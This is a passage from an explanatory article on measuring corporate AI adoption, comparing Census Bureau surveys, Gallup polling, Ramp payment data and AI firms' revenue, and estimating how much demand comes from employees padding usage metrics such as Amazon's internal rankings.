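The official American figure is much lower. The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. For the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to a table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which Kent Applied, a healthcare AI consultancy, updates with each new survey.

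Businesses aren't ranked on the AI use they report to the Census Bureau, and employees who inflate their own use would hardly affect the results. A company where some employees run dummy tasks almost certainly has others who use AI for real work, so it would be right to answer "yes" when asked whether it uses AI. The wording of the question is a much bigger source of error.

Until the autumn of 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording focused on production rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the Bureau changed it to "in any of its business functions", and the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new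 question rather than a sudden rush to use AI.

The Bureau had learned from interviews that the old question confused people. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation. Some respondents didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question didn't apply to them. Others first answered no, but on further discussion turned out to be using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

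The new question may still give too low a figure. In Europe, far more firms use AI for any purpose than for production. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed applied that pattern to the United States and predicted that a broad question would find 34% of firms using AI, twice what the Census Bureau then measured. European firms go through a list of eight technologies, including speech and image recognition, which can remind people of tools they wouldn't think of when answering a single general question. The person who fills in the form may also not know whether colleagues use AI. About a tenth of respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025, according to Allen.

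In October 2026 the wording changed again, this time for political reasons. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that, because of an executive order, the Bureau now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly known as artificial intelligence. The rate slipped from 24.6% in the last survey with the old term to 24.2% in the first with the new one. That fall is not unusual, since the rate had dropped 1.4 points between two surveys early in the year without any change of wording. But the Bureau also replaced its technical examples, such as "natural language processing", with everyday ones, such as customer service and pricing. The odd name could have lowered the figure while the clearer examples raised it, so the small change doesn't prove that the name made no difference.

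Much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 25% and Gallup's 52% arises because the Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts workers. The Bureau gives a shop with three employees the same weight as Amazon. Allen notes that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce. Those large firms use AI more. Willison's chart puts their rate at 40.7%, averaged over six surveys up to early October, against 23.3% for firms with one to four employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that the figure rises to 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees.

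### Following the money

Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or interpretation of a question. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills for businesses, counts a customer as an AI adopter if it paid anything for an AI product that month. Its sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives the latest figure, 56.8% for October, which is more than double the Census Bureau's.

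The size of Ramp's customers can't explain the whole difference. Half of its small businesses were paying for AI in September, while the Census Bureau's averages were between 21% and 24% for each group of firms with fewer than 50 employees. Ramp's rate was 43.2% even among construction firms. The likelier explanation is that businesses that manage their spending through an online platform are also quicker to buy other software. Ramp also counts payments over a month, while the Census Bureau asks about use in the past two weeks. A business that pays for a subscription nobody opens would count as an adopter for Ramp but should answer no to the Census Bureau.

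In other ways Ramp's figure is too low. Ramp acknowledges that it misses free tools and personal accounts that employees use for work. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index leaves out AI features built into other software. Ramp was right to criticise the Census Bureau's old question, but the Bureau has since replaced it and a wide gap remains between their figures. As Benaich argues, such a gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong, because they describe different populations.

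Payment data are more useful for measuring how intensively firms use AI. According to Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, the median firm that pays for AI spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200. That is roughly 625 times as much, but a firm at either level counts as one adopter in the index. Kharazian also estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue.

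Ramp began to emphasise intensity of use in June. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), Kharazian justified the change by writing that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". But the index rose by about one percentage point in October, and at that pace it would take another three and a half years to reach 100%. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* gives a better reason. In it, Kharazian admits to sometimes questioning the value of the adoption share. More than half of businesses already pay for AI, so growth now has to come largely from customers who use more of it.

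Spending is also an imperfect measure of use, because prices change. In the spring of 2026, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic cost more than earlier ones, so a company's bill could grow while its use stayed flat. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* therefore calls spending an indirect signal at best. It also notes that agents can use far more tokens than older tools for the same task.

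By the autumn prices were falling. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, the number of tokens used by the Ramp customers whose token use it tracks rose by 37.1%, but their spending on tokens rose by only 8.9%. The average price therefore fell by about a fifth:

1.089 ÷ 1.371 ≈ 0.79

AI use that month would have appeared to boom if measured in tokens but to grow modestly if measured in dollars, and the number of people using AI may not have changed.

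AI companies' revenue is the broadest measure of money spent on AI. In May, Roytburg put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at more than $70 billion. This figure is a poor guide to adoption at work because it includes people who pay for a chatbot at home, leaves out other suppliers, and counts wasted tokens as sales. But it reflects money that somebody had to pay, so it is a reasonable starting point for judging how much padding matters to the industry.

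| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs | No common figure; Amazon's target is more than 80% of developers each week | People who used a company AI tool | Too high if staff run dummy tasks, too low if they use personal accounts |
| Staff survey (Kemp) | 52%, second quarter of 2026 | Employees who use AI in their role, however rarely | Too high if people want to seem up to date |
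| Census Bureau survey (Kent Applied) | 25.0%, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Businesses that used AI in any function | Too low if the respondent doesn't know about it or forgets a tool |
| Card and bill payments (Kharazian) | 56.8%, October 2026 | Ramp customers that paid for AI that month | Too high for all businesses, though it misses free tools |
| AI firms' revenue (Roytburg) | More than $70 billion a year, May 2026 | Sales by OpenAI and Anthropic | Includes consumers and wasted tokens, leaves out other suppliers |

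### How much of the demand for AI could be padding

Neither Roytburg nor Clubic estimated how much of the demand for AI is padding, but Meta's token total makes a rough estimate possible.

Prices differ between models, and companies usually pay more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Assume an average of between $1 and $5 per million tokens. Meta's 60 trillion tokens are 60 million lots of a million, so they would cost:

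60 million × $1 = $60 million

60 million × $5 = $300 million

A run rate of $70 billion a year is about $5.8 billion a month, so Meta's use in those 30 days would equal 1% to 5% of what OpenAI and Anthropic took in. That is a lot for one company, but it includes all the real work Meta's staff did with AI. If a quarter of the tokens were padding, the waste would be 0.3% to 1.3% of the two firms' revenue.

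The true figure is probably near the bottom of the range, or below it. Customers tracked by Ramp paid OpenAI and Anthropic an average of $0.76 per million tokens in late September and $0.56 in late October. At those prices, Meta's total would have cost $34 million to $46 million, less than 1% of a month's revenue. But Meta used its tokens in the spring, when prices may have been higher, and its rates aren't public. The reports also don't show how much of the total went to outside suppliers.

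Other companies had rankings too. For the industry as a whole, the share of revenue that comes from padding is:

share of revenue from companies where staff pad × share of those companies' spending that is padding

If companies with rankings brought in 30% of the revenue, and a fifth of their spending was padding, the waste would be 6% of revenue. Their share may be fairly low if Luria is right that the largest technology companies don't provide an outsized share of the revenue. Kharazian's finding about concentration is more worrying, because the 1% of businesses that provide most of the revenue are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and some of them may well encourage tokenmaxxing. But even if staff at all of them were padding, and a tenth of the spending was waste, that would be 8% of revenue. For padding to account for half of the revenue,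 well over half of the spending at these companies would have to be pointless, and nothing in the reporting suggests that.

Padding could distort revenue growth much more than total revenue. Suppose the two firms' monthly revenue rises from $5 billion to $5.8 billion, and $0.2 billion of the increase comes from needless tasks. Padding is about 3% of the revenue but a quarter of the growth. An investor who assumed that growth would continue at the same rate could badly overestimate future revenue, and could then underestimate it by making the same assumption about the slower growth after companies shut their rankings and capped their spending.

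Among the top 1% of Ramp's customers, AI spending per employee in September was 3.1% below its July peak, and total spending on tokens had barely grown for two months. Kharazian thinks falling prices were the main cause. The end of tokenmaxxing seems a less likely explanation, because the number of tokens kept rising over the same period, and Meta and Amazon had closed their rankings before the July peak. Ramp's figures are only weak evidence about those two companies, since its customers may not include either.

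A test based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue misses padded use of AI models that companies run on their own servers. These needless tasks bring no money to either firm but still use computing power and electricity. Clubic's worry about forecasts is most plausible in such cases, especially for a company like Amazon that builds its own data centres. Such a company would need to separate padded use from real use before deciding how many more to build.

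### Amazon's "normalised deployments"

News outlets describe normalised deployments, the measure Amazon was using by the time it closed Kirorank, in two ways that would give different results. According to heise online, it measures how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. The Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, describes it as AI-assisted code that ships. Suppose two engineers both use AI every week, but one ships one change a week and the other ships ten. They could get the same score under heise online's description, even though the second engineer would score ten times as high under the Miami Herald's.

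A "normalised" figure is usually a raw count divided by something to make it comparable. None of the outlets gives the formula, but a plausible guess is that the count is divided by the number of engineers, since Amazon's retail division was already tracking weekly deployments per engineer in April. A team of 20 engineers that deployed 60 times a week would then score 3, the same as a team of 5 that deployed 15 times.

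If Spider's Web is right that engineers will game the new measure, the obvious way is to split changes. Deploying one change in four parts quadruples the count, even if the count is divided by the number of engineers. Adjusting for the amount of code in each change might prevent this, but could reward needlessly long code.

An easier trick, which would be hard to spot, is to write the code by hand and ask Kiro to add a comment, so that the deployment counts as AI-assisted. Like the 150 developers' dummy tasks, this makes adoption look higher than it is, but the company still gets working software and pays almost nothing for the AI.

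The most harmful response would be to choose different work for the sake of a good score. An engineer might ship a series of small, safe changes and put off fixing the error that Spider's Web gave as an example, which is hidden deep in the system. The error would remain, even though no one had faked anything.

Deployment counts will probably be gamed less than Kirorank was. Anyone can give an agent a pointless task in a minute, but a deployment normally has to pass tests and often a colleague's review, and the engineer may have to answer for it if it breaks something. At the company He and colleagues studied, the doubling target gave developers a similar reason to split their work into smaller changes, yet the average change got larger. But this was only one company, and because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code, some splitting could have gone unnoticed.

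Spider's Web also predicted another cobra effect, in which the new measure would make the problem worse. Kirorank arguably had that effect, because it was supposed to encourage useful work with AI and ended up rewarding useless work. Splitting changes into smaller deployments wouldn't necessarily do harm, and many engineers prefer small deployments because they are easier to check and undo. Spider's Web is probably right that some people will game the new measure, but wrong to expect as much waste as Kirorank caused.

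Engineers would have more reason to look for ways to inflate their scores if Amazon attached badges to them or promotion committees began to ask for them. Amazon could look for signs of this in its records by checking whether the average code change shrank after the measure was introduced, and how many AI-assisted deployments contain only a line or two from AI. If deployments per engineer doubled while each change became half as large, the score would improve even though the company was shipping the same amount of code.
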